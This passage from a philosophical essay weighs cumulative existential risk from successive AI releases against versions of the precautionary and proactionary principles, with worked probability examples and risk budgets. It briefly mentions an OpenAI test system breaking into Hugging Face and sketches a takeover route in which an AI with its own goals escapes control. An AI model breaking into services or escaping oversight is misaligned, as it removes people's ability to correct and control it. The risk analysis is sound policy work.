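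The warning is sound, but Häggström assumes 2% only for the sake of argument, and it is unclear what should count as a release. If an update such as GPT-6.2 has much the same design and abilities as its predecessor, most of its dangers may already have had a chance to appear, and giving it another 2% would count the same risk twice. Counting only public releases would also leave out risks from systems still being tested, such as the OpenAI system that broke into Hugging Face.

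A more general formula allows for these differences:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Here each p is the risk from one release, given that all the earlier ones went safely. The formula is correct whether the p's stay the same, rise or fall, and much of the disagreement about accumulating risk is about which of these will happen.

### Whether repeated risks make ruin certain

In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb, a writer on extreme risks, and his colleagues make a much stronger claim than Häggström. They argue that someone who accepts a tiny risk of ruin as a one-off, and survives, has just as good a reason to accept the next one, and that if he keeps doing so he will "eventually go bust with probability 1". They apply this to risks as small as 1 in 10,000 and conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

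Repeated small risks eventually make catastrophe inevitable if the risk never falls below some fixed level above zero and the series never ends, but this can take a very long time. With one release a month and a risk of 1 in 10,000 each time, the cumulative risk would take almost 580 years to reach 50%. Over 35 such releases, the total risk is about 0.35%. That may still be too high, but catastrophe is far from inevitable.

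Ruin may also never become certain, even in an endless series of releases. The table compares four ways the risk might develop. In each, the first release carries a 2% risk as far as anyone can tell beforehand.

| Risk per release | Total after 10 releases | Total after 35 releases | Total if releases never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2% | 18% | 51% | 100% |
| 2%, then half as much each time | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
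| 2% divided by the number of the release | 5.7% | 8.0% | 100% |
| Equally likely to be 4% every time or zero every time | 17% | 38% | 50% |

If the risk of ruin starts at 2% and halves with each release, the separate risks add up to 4% (2% + 1% + 0.5% and so on). The exact cumulative risk always stays just under that. In general, as long as no single release is certain to be fatal, eventual ruin is certain only if the sum of the separate risks grows without limit.

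In the third case, the risks are 2%, 1%, 0.67%, 0.5% and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so ruin is eventually certain, unlike in the previous case. But the sum grows so slowly that the cumulative risk would reach 50% only after about 600 trillion releases, so the difference hardly matters in practice.

In the last case, nobody knows whether companies' alignment methods work for all their models or have a flaw that gives every model a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe. Someone who thinks these equally likely will put the risk of the first release at 2%. If the methods work, humanity survives any number of releases, so the chance of lasting survival is one half. Multiplying 98% by itself for each release would be a mistake, because the risk of every release depends on whether the methods have the same flaw. Even so, a 50% chance of extinction would be appalling.

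It is hard to tell whether the risk from AI models is falling. OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face incident suggests that each generation may be better aligned than the last. But each is also more capable, so a failure could do more harm. The total risk across generations will stay small only if safety keeps improving faster than the danger grows.

Taleb's argument is still a good objection to some policies. If a company accepts any release with a risk below 2%, its rule never requires it to reduce the risk or stop, and following that rule indefinitely could make ruin certain. The argument is much weaker against a company that takes one small risk, or a limited number of risks, each smaller than the last. It also doesn't fully justify doing nothing, because background risk from causes such as nuclear war accumulates in the same way.

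### What a clean record shows

No AI model has yet caused an existential catastrophe, but that doesn't show that the risk per release is tiny. It takes a very large number of safe trials to support a claim of safety, and a single disaster refutes it. Taleb and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning from past survival to calling Russian roulette safe because nobody died last time.

The number of safe releases needed to rule out a risk depends on the size of the risk. If every release carried a 2% risk, the first three would all be safe 94% of the time, and the first 35 would all be safe 49% of the time. Even with an 8% risk, 35 releases would all be safe about once in 20 tries. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 10,000 by the same 1-in-20 standard would take nearly 30,000 safe releases.

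A record of safe releases is some evidence that later ones will be safe. The person described earlier thinks it equally likely either that every release carries a 4% risk or that none does. After three safe releases, she should lower her probability for the dangerous case from 50% to 47%. After 35, it should be 19%, and she should put the risk of the next release at about 0.8%. But to gather that much evidence, she would have to accept 35 releases that, by her initial estimate, carried a 38% chance of extinction in total.

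These calculations understate the risk from AI companies' future models, because they assume those models will be only as dangerous as past ones. Häggström thinks there has been no disaster so far mostly because the models have not been capable enough to cause one. Suppose the risk starts at 0.1% and doubles with each release. The first five releases then have about a 97% chance of passing without a disaster, which would look like an excellent record, but the next five have a 71% chance of causing at least one.

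Some dangers may also take time to appear. Häggström notes that people often keep discovering new abilities in a leading model for many months after its release. If companies launch its successor within weeks, they add new risks before they know how the earlier ones turned out.

Taleb and colleagues do rely on past survival in one case. They argue that natural variation must be very safe for life on Earth as a whole, because the planet has survived trillions of variations over three billion years. This is consistent with their point about Russian roulette, since the number of trials is so much greater. The record may still be weaker evidence than it looks, because people could only ever find themselves on a planet where life had survived.

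### When each release passes and the series fails

Many versions of the precautionary principle say that people should hold back from an activity if its possible harm is serious enough and likely enough. Thoma (2022), in *Time for caution*, points out that the risks that reach these thresholds have usually built up through many separate decisions. The principle may therefore never call for caution if people apply it to one decision at a time, and it is effective only if it governs a person's choices over time.

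Vredenburgh applies this problem of scope to AI. Each decision to develop or deploy a slightly more advanced system adds very little to the probability of extinction, while the benefits may be large. A regulator who considers one such decision alone will probably allow it, but may find the total risk far too high when considering all of them together. The precautionary principle includes no rule for choosing between these scopes.

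Suppose a regulator blocks anything with a 1% or greater chance of causing a catastrophe, and companies plan thirty releases with a risk of 0.1% each. Every release would pass, although their cumulative risk of about 3% exceeds the limit. A company could also exploit the rule by splitting a release with a 3% risk into four stages, each with a risk below 1%.

Thoma thinks people will be tempted to put off stopping even if they keep a running total of the risk. In the example, the total first exceeds 1% at the eleventh release, so the regulator could allow ten and block the next. But real thresholds are vague, and if nobody knows whether the limit is 0.9% or 1.2%, no single release seems to cross it. People also tend to ignore risks that are already behind them. Once ten releases have gone safely, the danger from those ten is over, and the eleventh looks no worse than the first did.

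Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will take a long enough view on their own, given how they have handled climate change. She says that narrow and broad scopes lead to opposite recommendations, so regulators have no shared recommendation to follow. The choice may then depend on political culture or how far ahead a government happens to look.

A related problem arises even when all the options are considered together. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) studies two ways to stop the principle from forbidding every tiny increase in catastrophic risk. One is to ignore small differences in risk, but he proves that, under some technical conditions, this makes preferences circular. Suppose each release adds 0.1% to the risk. A government that ignored differences of that size could prefer one release to none, two to one, and so on up to thirty, but still prefer none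 to thirty, because a difference of 3% is too large to ignore.

The other way is to ignore risks below a threshold. This avoids the circle, but Stefánsson shows that a government then cannot judge policies separately. It must evaluate together every policy it will ever consider, which he says is obviously not feasible. These results count against a rule only if a good rule must avoid them, and a committed defender of precaution could accept them. Still, they suggest that the problem of scope comes from using thresholds at all, and that more far-sighted regulators would still face it.

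A person who maximises expected utility does not have this problem if her utility has an upper limit. Suppose she rates extinction at 0, life now at 85 and flourishing at 100, and that not launching is safe. She will accept a 2% risk of extinction only if a successful launch would raise life from 85 to at least 86.7. A second launch with the same risk would have to raise it to at least 88.5. After eight such launches, life would have to be at 99.9, and no further improvement could justify a ninth. The cumulative risk of the eight launches is 15%, which is also the most she would accept for a single launch that was otherwise certain to bring flourishing.

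A developer who weighs what each release would add against what it could destroy needs no record of past risks, because each success leaves her with less to gain and more to lose. This limits the risks she will accept. A gambler who stakes everything on each bet has no such limit, because he can always double his money again. But the developer's method works only if she is honest about what each release would add. A company that counts the same future cure for cancer as a benefit of ten successive models will accept far too much risk.

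### A budget for the whole series

A more direct remedy would be for regulators to set a total risk budget, which is the cumulative risk they would accept from all advanced AI models over some period. Each model would use up part of the budget. When it ran out, companies would have to stop until they could show that the next model added almost no risk.

If 35 equally risky releases shared a total risk budget of 2%, each could carry a risk of at most 0.058%, or about 1 in 1,730. That is roughly 35 times stricter than allowing 2% for each. A shared budget would also remove the advantage of splitting one dangerous release into several stages, because the stages together would use as much of the budget as the single release. Developers would also have a reason to make each model safer, since this would leave more of the budget for later ones.

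The main weakness of a risk budget is that nobody can tell whether an AI model has a 0.058% chance of causing a catastrophe or ten times that. At the higher figure, the 35 releases would have a cumulative risk of 18%, while the official accounts would still show 2%. Companies would also have an incentive to produce low estimates. Regulators could leave a wide margin for error or limit something easier to observe, such as the number of models above a certain level of capability.

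Everyone would also need to share one risk budget. If five companies each allowed themselves a 2% risk, the total risk would be almost 10%. A shared budget could make things worse if companies raced to use it before their competitors did, so regulators would have to divide it in advance or make companies bid for shares. Countries outside the agreement could still take whatever risks they liked. Even so, the task is smaller than the one Stefánsson calls infeasible, because it covers one kind of risk and only a few companies can build the most advanced models.

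The temptation that Thoma describes could also undermine a risk budget. After a series of safe releases, companies will say that the past risks no longer matter and ask for a fresh allowance. Sometimes a clean record does make a hidden flaw less likely, and regulators should then count less risk against the budget for the next model. But they should not restore what earlier models used merely because nothing went wrong, since a budget that refills after every success does not limit the total risk. This is a reason to commit to the rule before a popular new model is waiting for approval.

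The philosopher Toby Ord has similarly proposed a constitution for humanity that would commit each generation to a diminishing share of a finite budget covering all existential risks. If the first generation could use 1%, the second 0.5% and each later generation half as much as the one before, the total would never reach 2%. Later generations would have to accept far smaller shares than their ancestors, and they could always vote to change the constitution.

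## What the precautionary principle says, and its restriction to ruin

A risk budget works only if someone can estimate how dangerous each AI model is. Regulators and environmental campaigners developed the precautionary principle for cases where the harm might be serious but nobody can estimate the risk. It is a family of rules that permit or require protective action before anyone has proved the harm will occur. The rules differ enough that a person could reasonably accept one and reject another.

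### Three official versions

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage.

In 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a more demanding version. Their statement, in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established how the harm would occur. The statement also places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

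The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out a procedure for officials. They start with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible. If it gives reasonable grounds for concern but can't determine the risk, they make a political decision about whether to act, and may decide to do nothing. Any measures must be proportionate and not aim at zero risk. Officials must also compare the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, and review the measures as the science improves.

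The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes a template by the economist Alan Randall that makes versions of the principle easier to compare. Under it, people should respond with a sufficiently powerful remedy when a threat is serious enough and the evidence for it is strong enough. Versions differ in how serious the threat, how strong the evidence and how powerful the remedy must be, and the table gives all three for each version.

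| Version | Threshold of harm | Threshold of evidence | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, Rio 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Less than full certainty, with no stated minimum | Don't use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Science and Environmental Health Network, Wingspread 1998 | Any harm to health or the environment | Some causal links may be unproven, with no stated minimum | Take precautionary measures, and make the proponent prove safety |
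| European Commission, 2000 | Harm to health or the environment beyond the level society has chosen to accept | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation | Decide openly whether to act, and keep any measures proportionate |

Only the Commission's version sets a minimum standard of evidence. Officials can meet it with the opinion of a minority of scientists, provided those scientists are credible and reputable. The minority provision would matter for AI, because respected researchers disagree about whether there is a serious danger.

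None of the three documents mentions AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a study of international law, treats AI's threat to humanity as a scientifically unsettled risk that could therefore, in theory, require precautionary regulation. It cites California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill aimed to prevent catastrophes caused by models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". A law about such models has to rely on reasoning and on evidence from weaker systems, so the precautionary case for it depends heavily on how low the threshold of evidence is.

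### Weak and strong versions

Rio is a weak version of the principle because it only rules out lack of proof as an excuse for inaction, while Wingspread is a strong version because it requires action. Sunstein considers the weak versions trivial, since nobody thinks that regulators should wait for absolute proof. The philosopher Daniel Steel replies that people often do use the lack of proof as a reason to wait. Asbestos is a standard example. By the time scientists had established its link to lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, opponents of AI regulation now rely on scientific uncertainty in the same way. The weak version would rule out that argument, but opponents could still argue that a particular measure costs too much.

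Some weak versions require even less. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon points out that if the principle merely permits precautions, a government can comply without ever taking any. Critics object that strong versions forbid the precautions as well as the risks, because both can do harm.

The principle can also govern different parts of a decision. As a rule of choice, it determines which option to take. One such rule is maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Another is minimax regret, which selects the option that could fall least far short of the best choice in hindsight. Both rules look cautious, but they can lead to opposite choices. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of a lake that may be dying. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, be unnecessary or fail, and in every case it would harm animals that drink the water. If the death of the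 lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, adding the chemical leads to −5, −5 or −17 in those three cases, and doing nothing leads to −12, 0 or −12. Maximin favours doing nothing, because its worst outcome is −12 rather than −17. Minimax regret favours adding the chemical, because that could turn out at most 5 worse than doing nothing, while doing nothing could turn out 7 worse than adding it.

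A rule of evidence concerns what to assume while the facts are unclear. Scientists usually take more care to avoid false alarms than missed discoveries, but a regulator may reasonably prefer a false alarm to a missed danger. For example, toxicologists often set the limit for people at one hundredth of the dose that seems acceptable in animals. Critics object that giving more weight to evidence of harm will distort people's beliefs in the long run, but regulators can avoid this by treating the safety margin as a working assumption and leaving the scientific question open.

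A rule of procedure concerns how people reach a decision, including whom they consult and who has to produce the evidence. Rio is a rule of this kind, because it excludes one kind of argument without choosing any policy. Wingspread combines all three kinds of rule. An AI company could satisfy a rule of procedure by publishing its safety tests and consulting the public, and then launch a model that a rule of choice would have stopped.

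### Gardiner's conditions for using maximin

Maximin is too cautious to be a general rule, so Stephen Gardiner, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), limits it to certain cases, using criteria suggested by the political philosopher John Rawls. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three main conditions:

- Nobody can know the probabilities, or any estimates are extremely insecure.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
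- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.

Gardiner adds that only realistic threats count.

The first condition seems to hold for superintelligence, since Hinton's two estimates of the danger, 10% and more than 50%, are unreliable. But it is odd for the case for caution to depend on not knowing the probabilities. If researchers established that the risk was 30%, Gardiner's rule would stop applying, although the danger would be no smaller. Lara Buchak's *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that the precautionary principle has a better foundation in giving bad outcomes extra weight, as her own theory allows, even when people know the probabilities. On that view the first condition is unnecessary, but a large enough benefit can still outweigh the worst case, even with its extra weight.

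Extinction clearly meets the second condition. But maximin still gives no guidance if humanity could also die out from other causes, such as nuclear war, and the requirement of realism does not exclude those dangers. Gardiner's rule works best if a decision about AI would not change these other dangers, because people can then ignore them. People who hope that superintelligence would reduce the other dangers will not accept that assumption.

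The third condition is the most disputed. It holds for Häggström's taxi passenger, who has little use for five extra minutes, and it may hold for a healthy person in a rich country who is content with life. It doesn't hold for someone with a fatal disease that a superintelligence might cure, because that person has no acceptable minimum to protect. On the scale from 0 for extinction to 100 for flourishing, someone who rates life now at 99.9 cares little about the remaining 0.1, while someone who rates it at 40 cares a great deal about the other 60.

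The economist Jonathan Aldred instead takes the third condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them, however much people want the gain. Extinction may well be such an outcome, in which case the condition is easy to meet. But Bostrom would reject this reading, because his surgery comparison assumes that a large enough benefit can justify some risk of disaster.

The philosopher Greg Bognar also objects that Gardiner's rule adds nothing new, because in the cases it covers, people would reach the same decision by treating every outcome as equally likely and maximising expected utility. If extinction scores 0 and flourishing scores 100, a launch with even odds of each scores 50. Someone who rates present life at 85 would refuse the launch, as maximin advises. Someone who rates it at 40 would accept, but Gardiner's third condition excludes that case. Bognar's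 argument is weakest in its use of equal odds, which present ignorance as knowledge. The odds also depend on how people list the outcomes. Adding a permanent dictatorship would cut the chance of extinction from a half to a third, although nobody had learned anything.

### Whether the principle is incoherent

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that the principle cannot serve as a rule of choice at all, because it contradicts other reasonable requirements. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the argument and replies to it. Peterson calls an outcome fatal if it is bad enough to call for precaution. His argument has four premises:

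1. Precaution: if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, people should prefer the other act, provided the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely.
2. Compensation, which Peterson calls the Archimedean condition: if a good outcome becomes less likely and a less good but non-fatal one more likely, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome makes up for this exactly.
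3. Dominance: if one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, people do not prefer the other.
4. Total order: people can compare any two acts, never prefer each of two acts to the other, and have no circular preferences.

Peterson proved that the four premises cannot all be true, and concluded that precaution is the one to give up.

Suppose, as a simplified case, that act A has a 90% chance of a large benefit and a 10% chance of disaster, while act B has a 95% chance of a small benefit and a 5% chance of disaster. If 10% counts as sufficiently more likely than 5%, precaution requires people to prefer B. But by the second premise, some reduction in the chance of disaster exactly makes up for the smaller benefit. If that reduction is from 10% to 5%, the acts are equally good, so B can't also be better.

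Boyer-Kassem has three replies. The first is that Peterson's framework requires a complete list of possible outcomes, while many writers think the principle matters most when nobody has one. For instance, nobody listed ozone damage as a possible outcome of using certain refrigerants before scientists discovered it. This reply limits the scope of Peterson's proof but does not refute it.

His second reply is that someone can accept the principle without accepting compensation. Calling an outcome fatal means that ordinary benefits can't make up for it, which contradicts the second premise.

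The third reply concerns Peterson's statement of the precautionary premise, which counts only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. Boyer-Kassem imagines a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant. Suppose one repair method would kill the team in a single scenario, which has a 10% chance, and another would kill them in any of eight scenarios, each with a 4% chance. Peterson's premise favours the second method because 4% is less than 10%, but no supporter of precaution would agree, since that method's total risk is 32%.

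This last reply exposes a real fault, but correcting it may not be enough. Acts A and B have only one fatal outcome each, so if the corrected rule puts a lower chance of disaster ahead of every benefit, its ranking of them still conflicts with compensation. The defence therefore depends mainly on the second reply, which makes the principle consistent but commits its supporters to saying that no benefit, not even a cure for every cancer, could justify an appreciable increase in the chance of disaster.

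### A version limited to ruin

Taleb and colleagues apply the principle only to risks of ruin, where the harm could be total, irreversible and systemic. Systemic harm can spread through a whole system instead of staying in one place. In such cases, they argue, nobody should go ahead without being nearly certain that the action is safe. For lesser harms, they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which precaution is one consideration among others.

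They also look at whether a single event could outweigh all the others together. This can happen with wealth, because one person can own more than the poorest two billion people, but not with heart attacks, because no single day could account for 99% of a year's total. Statisticians say that quantities like wealth have fat tails. For such quantities, a long quiet period reveals little about the worst that could happen. Financial markets, for example, seemed stable for years before the crash of 2008.

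By these criteria, Taleb and colleagues do not apply the principle to small-scale nuclear power. A reactor accident can be terrible, but researchers have studied the dangers extensively and the damage is far from global. Taleb and colleagues would apply the principle if nuclear power grew so much that the danger stopped being local. They also exclude vaccination, because it does not carry a systemic risk.

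Taleb and colleagues place genetically modified crops firmly within the principle's scope. The crops can breed with wild plants, and nobody can then separate the two. Farmers grow the same few varieties over huge areas, and almost everyone eats them. By 2014 nearly 90% of American maize was genetically modified. In traditional breeding, a harmful variety tends to die out locally before it spreads, but engineers can introduce a new gene across a continent within a few years. Taleb and colleagues therefore want severe limits on these crops. They dismiss the argument that the crops could prevent famine, comparing it to advising poor people to play Russian roulette for money.

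The later record has been much better than this warning might suggest. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no good evidence that foods from these crops were less safe to eat than other foods, and no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems. It did find that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a major problem for farmers. That harm developed gradually, and farmers can respond to it.

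Taleb and colleagues could answer that a few decades without ruin prove very little, and statistically they would be right. If the risk were the same every year, thirty growing seasons without a global disaster would rule out, at 95% confidence, only an annual risk above about 10%. Still, the record suggests that their criteria are too broad. Taleb and colleagues explain how a modified gene could spread, but they give no specific route from that spread to the ruin of humanity. Almost any new thing that spreads widely and has unknown effects would meet their criteria, and most such things turn out not to be catastrophic.

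### Whether AI meets the criteria

Most AI products do not meet these criteria. If a hospital's diagnostic system makes mistakes, the hospital can stop using it, and other hospitals can learn from the failure. A mistake in a model used by thousands of hospitals would spread further but still wouldn't threaten humanity's survival, so ordinary risk management suits both cases.

A superintelligence that escaped human control would meet these conditions much more clearly than modified crops do. The loss could be total and permanent. Software can copy itself across the world in minutes, far faster than a gene can spread through wild plants. A single event would also matter more than all the smaller accidents before it, and nobody is close to near-certainty that such a system would be safe. The case for including superintelligence is in one respect better than the case for modified crops, because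 researchers have described a specific route to ruin, in which an AI with its own goals gains enough power that people can't stop it. Critics dispute several steps of that route.

The hard cases are models between these two. Small amounts of nuclear power qualify for ordinary cost-benefit analysis because engineers can work out how far the damage from an accident would reach. Nobody can yet do this for an AI model that is somewhat more capable than the last one. A regulator who applied the principle to every model that could conceivably be dangerous would be applying it to most leading models, but one who waited for proof that a model could take over might apply it too late.

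Taleb and colleagues think that doubts about experts' models are a reason for more caution. Greater uncertainty makes both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes more likely, and an extremely good outcome can't make up for ruin. This is a fair answer to someone who says there is no need to worry because nobody knows what a superintelligence would do. But specific reasons to think that an AI could not take over, if sound, make ruin less likely rather than just widening the range of outcomes, so the argument doesn't answer them.

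They also prefer removing a threat to adding a new intervention, since interventions have side effects of their own. This advice favors refusing to build superintelligence over building a well-aligned one to protect people from other AI systems. But a worldwide inspection system to enforce a ban would also be a new intervention, so the advice doesn't settle what to do if some countries refuse to stop.

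### Infinite cost

Taleb and colleagues rule out gambling with ruin because they count ruin as infinitely bad. They measure a harm by adding up the destruction over all the time it lasts, and ruin lasts forever. Any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite loss gives an infinite expected loss. They conclude that no benefit can justify such a risk, because benefits are "necessarily finite".

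But a benefit that lasts forever is also infinite by this measure. If humanity would otherwise survive forever, an AI that made every future year 1% better would bring an infinite gain. If humanity would eventually die out, ruin removes only a limited number of years, so the loss is enormous but finite. Neither case involves both an infinite loss and a finite gain.

Treating ruin as an infinite loss also makes it impossible to ignore tiny probabilities. Taleb and colleagues reject the idea that scratching one's nose might end life on Earth through some chain of consequences, because they treat the chance as practically zero. That is sensible, but any probability above zero still gives an infinite expected loss. They need a threshold below which a risk doesn't count, and no threshold above zero is consistent with an infinite loss.

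The most serious difficulty is that every option carries some chance of ruin. Suppose that launching a superintelligence has a 10% chance of ending in extinction, and never launching one has a 5% chance because of war and disease. Both options have an infinite expected loss, so the rule can't rank them, and it couldn't even if the figures were 90% and 1%.

The obvious repair is to compare the probabilities directly. Suppose ruin would cost a large but finite amount L. Let p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub> be the chances of ruin under options A and B, and let g<sub>A</sub> and g<sub>B</sub> be the expected value of everything else. Option A is then better than option B by

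(g<sub>A</sub> − g<sub>B</sub>) − (p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>B</sub>)L.

As L grows, the second term eventually outweighs the first, unless the two chances of ruin are equal. So anyone who regards ruin as overwhelmingly bad should choose the option with the lowest chance of ruin, and consider other benefits only to break a tie. In the example, that means never launching, which has a 5% chance of ruin rather than 10%.

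This repair still puts survival first, but it no longer guarantees that holding back is right. If never launching carried a 12% chance of extinction, the same rule would favour launching. Supporters of precaution would also have to estimate which option was riskier, although they turned to the principle partly because nobody could make such estimates. They would only have to rank the risks, not estimate their exact size. They would also need to set a time limit, since over a long enough period the chance of extinction may approach 100% whatever people do.

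The repaired rule also sets no limit on how much may be sacrificed for safety. It would favour keeping all of humanity in poverty if that reduced the chance of ruin from 5% to 4.9999999%. Bostrom's maxipok has much the same fault. Stefánsson proves that one possible fix, treating very small differences in risk as ties, leads to circular preferences.

The remaining possibility is to give L a definite value. If present life counts as 0, flourishing as 1 and extinction as −L, and not launching is safe, then launching with a risk p of extinction is worthwhile when 1 − p > pL, or p < 1/(1 + L). An L of 999 permits a risk below 1 in 1,000, and an L of 999,999 permits one below 1 in a million. Rating present life at 85 on a scale from 0 for extinction to 100 for flourishing makes L about 5.7 and the limit 15%. These limits can be very strict, and few AI developers could show that they met them.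 But such a rule is ordinary expected utility with a very bad worst case, and it no longer forbids every gamble with ruin.

### How much precaution is enough

People who agree to investigate a risk before taking it still have to decide when to stop investigating. In *The Black Hole Challenge*, Munthe (2019) calls the downsides of investigating the "price of precaution", which includes the money spent, any risks the investigation creates and the benefits it delays. Officials who license medicines usually use a fixed standard of evidence to decide when to stop. The standard is partly arbitrary, but reaching a decision eventually matters more than collecting more data.

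Munthe doubts that this works when humanity's survival is at stake. If preventing extinction matters more than anything else, another year of research always seems worth the resources it takes, and so does the year after that. Work on the danger would eventually absorb all of society's resources. There is also more than one such danger, so a society that spent everything on asteroids would have nothing left for AI.

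Munthe compares concern about existential risk to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should practise a religion because even a small chance of eternal punishment outweighs any earthly inconvenience. Häggström gave three reasons why concern about existential risk is different. Religions make conflicting demands, so the wager supports no particular one. The scenarios behind existential risks have better evidence than those behind the wager. Häggström also asks only for a moderate effort. Munthe answers that people can also imagine many different catastrophes, that any minimum standard of evidence would be arbitrary, and that Häggström has to justify asking for only a moderate effort.

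His second answer is the least convincing for AI. A danger that leading researchers put at 10% or more would pass almost any reasonable threshold, even though the exact threshold may be arbitrary. The challenge is also much weaker if extinction is only finitely bad. Suppose a launch now carries a 20% risk of extinction, each year of research halves that risk, each year of delay lowers the value of a successful launch by one point from 100, and nothing else goes wrong in the meantime. If extinction is worth 0, the expected value is 80 for launching at once, 94.8 after four years and 94.4 after five, so four years of research is best. If extinction is worth −10,000 instead, the best delay is ten years. Only an infinite loss would justify waiting forever, because halving the risk again would then always outweigh another year's delay.

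Nobody knows how quickly research would reduce the risk from AI. Munthe thinks such calculations leave most of these questions unresolved, and he suggests two other ways to set a limit. The first is to identify an option that is good enough, after which further precaution becomes much harder to justify. He prefers an absolute standard for what counts as good enough, because an overwhelming stake would still override a compromise between the available options. But he has not worked out what that standard should be.

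His second suggestion, which he finds slightly more promising, is to agree on stopping points in advance. He thinks people are reluctant both to begin a large project with no clear end and to abandon one they have begun. Fixed stopping points would help with both problems, and they need only be reasonably well placed. He cites no psychological studies for this and expects readers to recognise it from experience.

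A pause on AI could follow the same plan. Governments could agree beforehand on which safety tests would end the pause, and on a date for deciding what to do if nobody had passed them. They would still have to choose the tests and the date without knowing how much risk would remain. Allowing a launch automatically on that date would be dangerous, because the research might have failed by then. It would be safer to require only a new decision, but governments could then extend the pause repeatedly.

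## The proactionary principle and the charge that precaution blocks useful innovation

If governments kept extending a pause on AI, they would keep postponing any good the technology could do. Some critics of the precautionary principle think its supporters routinely ignore this loss. These critics want regulators to presume that people may innovate until someone shows a good reason to stop them. The best-known rule of this kind is the proactionary principle, which the philosopher Max More proposed in 2004.

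### More's principle

More is a transhumanist, meaning that he wants people to use technology to overcome limits such as ageing. He wrote the principle after his organisation, the Extropy Institute, held a summit that criticised precaution. The first draft, More's *The Proactionary Principle*, had seven parts. A longer version followed in July 2005, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), and that November More (2005) circulated a nearly final text with ten parts. The main demands hardly changed:

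- Anyone who wants to restrict a technology has to prove the case for doing so.
- Decision makers should rely on science and explicit forecasts instead of public emotion, and use disinterested experts to reduce bias.
- They should count the costs of a restriction, including lost opportunities, as fully as the harms of the technology.
- They should treat natural and technological risks alike, and deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones.
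- They should consider a restriction only if the possible harm is both severe and reasonably likely, and keep the restriction in proportion to it.

The 2005 versions also require decision makers to set a trigger for revisiting their decision when conditions may have changed. The November text adds that people value different things and should make their own trade-offs where feasible. Someone choosing an experimental medicine can do this, but a risk of human extinction falls on everyone, so individuals cannot each decide whether to accept it.

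Max More complains that supporters of precaution imagine the worst a technology could do while assuming that doing without it is harmless. In his view, they overlook natural dangers such as infection and famine, and forget that people in poorer countries tend to be less healthy, so a rule that slows economic growth can itself cause deaths. He argues that if people had always followed the precautionary principle, they would have no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays. This is a fair criticism of a rule that demands proof of safety, but not of weak versions such as the Rio Declaration, which make no such demand.

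X-rays are a good example of what More calls learning by acting. Early machines burned some of the people who worked with them and gave others fatal cancers. Doctors learned from these injuries to use shielding and smaller doses, and they would have learned much less under a ban. But the early injuries affected few people, and everyone else could benefit from what doctors learned.

### Fuller and Lipińska's version

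The sociologist Steve Fuller and the lawyer Veronika Lipińska went further in *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014). For More, risk is a drawback that a technology's benefits may outweigh. Fuller and Lipińska see it more as an opportunity, because they think humanity advances by attempting things that may fail. They want the state to encourage risky experiments, including some on human genes, and to compensate the people they harm. The Breakthrough Institute's essay *The Proactionary Principle* describes critics of precaution who think government should put promoting humanity above protecting it.

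In the Breakthrough Institute interview *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, Fuller proposes that the proactionary principle should govern innovation in general, but he keeps precaution as a side constraint. Anyone who wanted to enforce precaution in a particular case would have to justify it.

Compensation makes this view more attractive than a simple licence to gamble with other people's health. It works if both the winners and the losers survive, so that the winners can pay. It would not help after an AI launch that killed everyone, including people who had never volunteered for the experiment.

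### What moderates on both sides accept

More presents his principle as a replacement for precaution, but much of it resembles the European Commission's procedure from 2000. The table compares them.

| Question | European Commission | More |
|---|---|---|
| What evidence should officials use? | As complete a scientific evaluation as possible | Available science and explicit forecasts |
| Which costs count? | Those of acting and of not acting | Those of the technology, of restricting it and of lost opportunities |
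| How strict may a restriction be? | Proportionate, without aiming at zero risk | Proportionate to the probable effects |
| When should officials review it? | As the science improves | At a trigger they set in advance |
| What if there are reasonable grounds for concern but no proof? | Officials may restrict the activity | The activity goes ahead unless its critics make their case |

The two differ mainly in the last row, but the Commission also gives health priority over economic considerations. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) praises most of the Commission's procedure but objects to that priority. He argues that a very slight improvement in health would not justify an enormous expense, and that large expenses can make people less healthy.

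Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, describe the underlying choice as whether to fix problems along the way or resolve them before acting. They note that people's preferences tend to depend on what they stand to gain or lose. A company that profits from higher production may want to start at once, while neighbours who fear for their water would rather wait for more certainty. AI companies have a similar interest in starting early, but so does a patient whose disease AI might help to cure.

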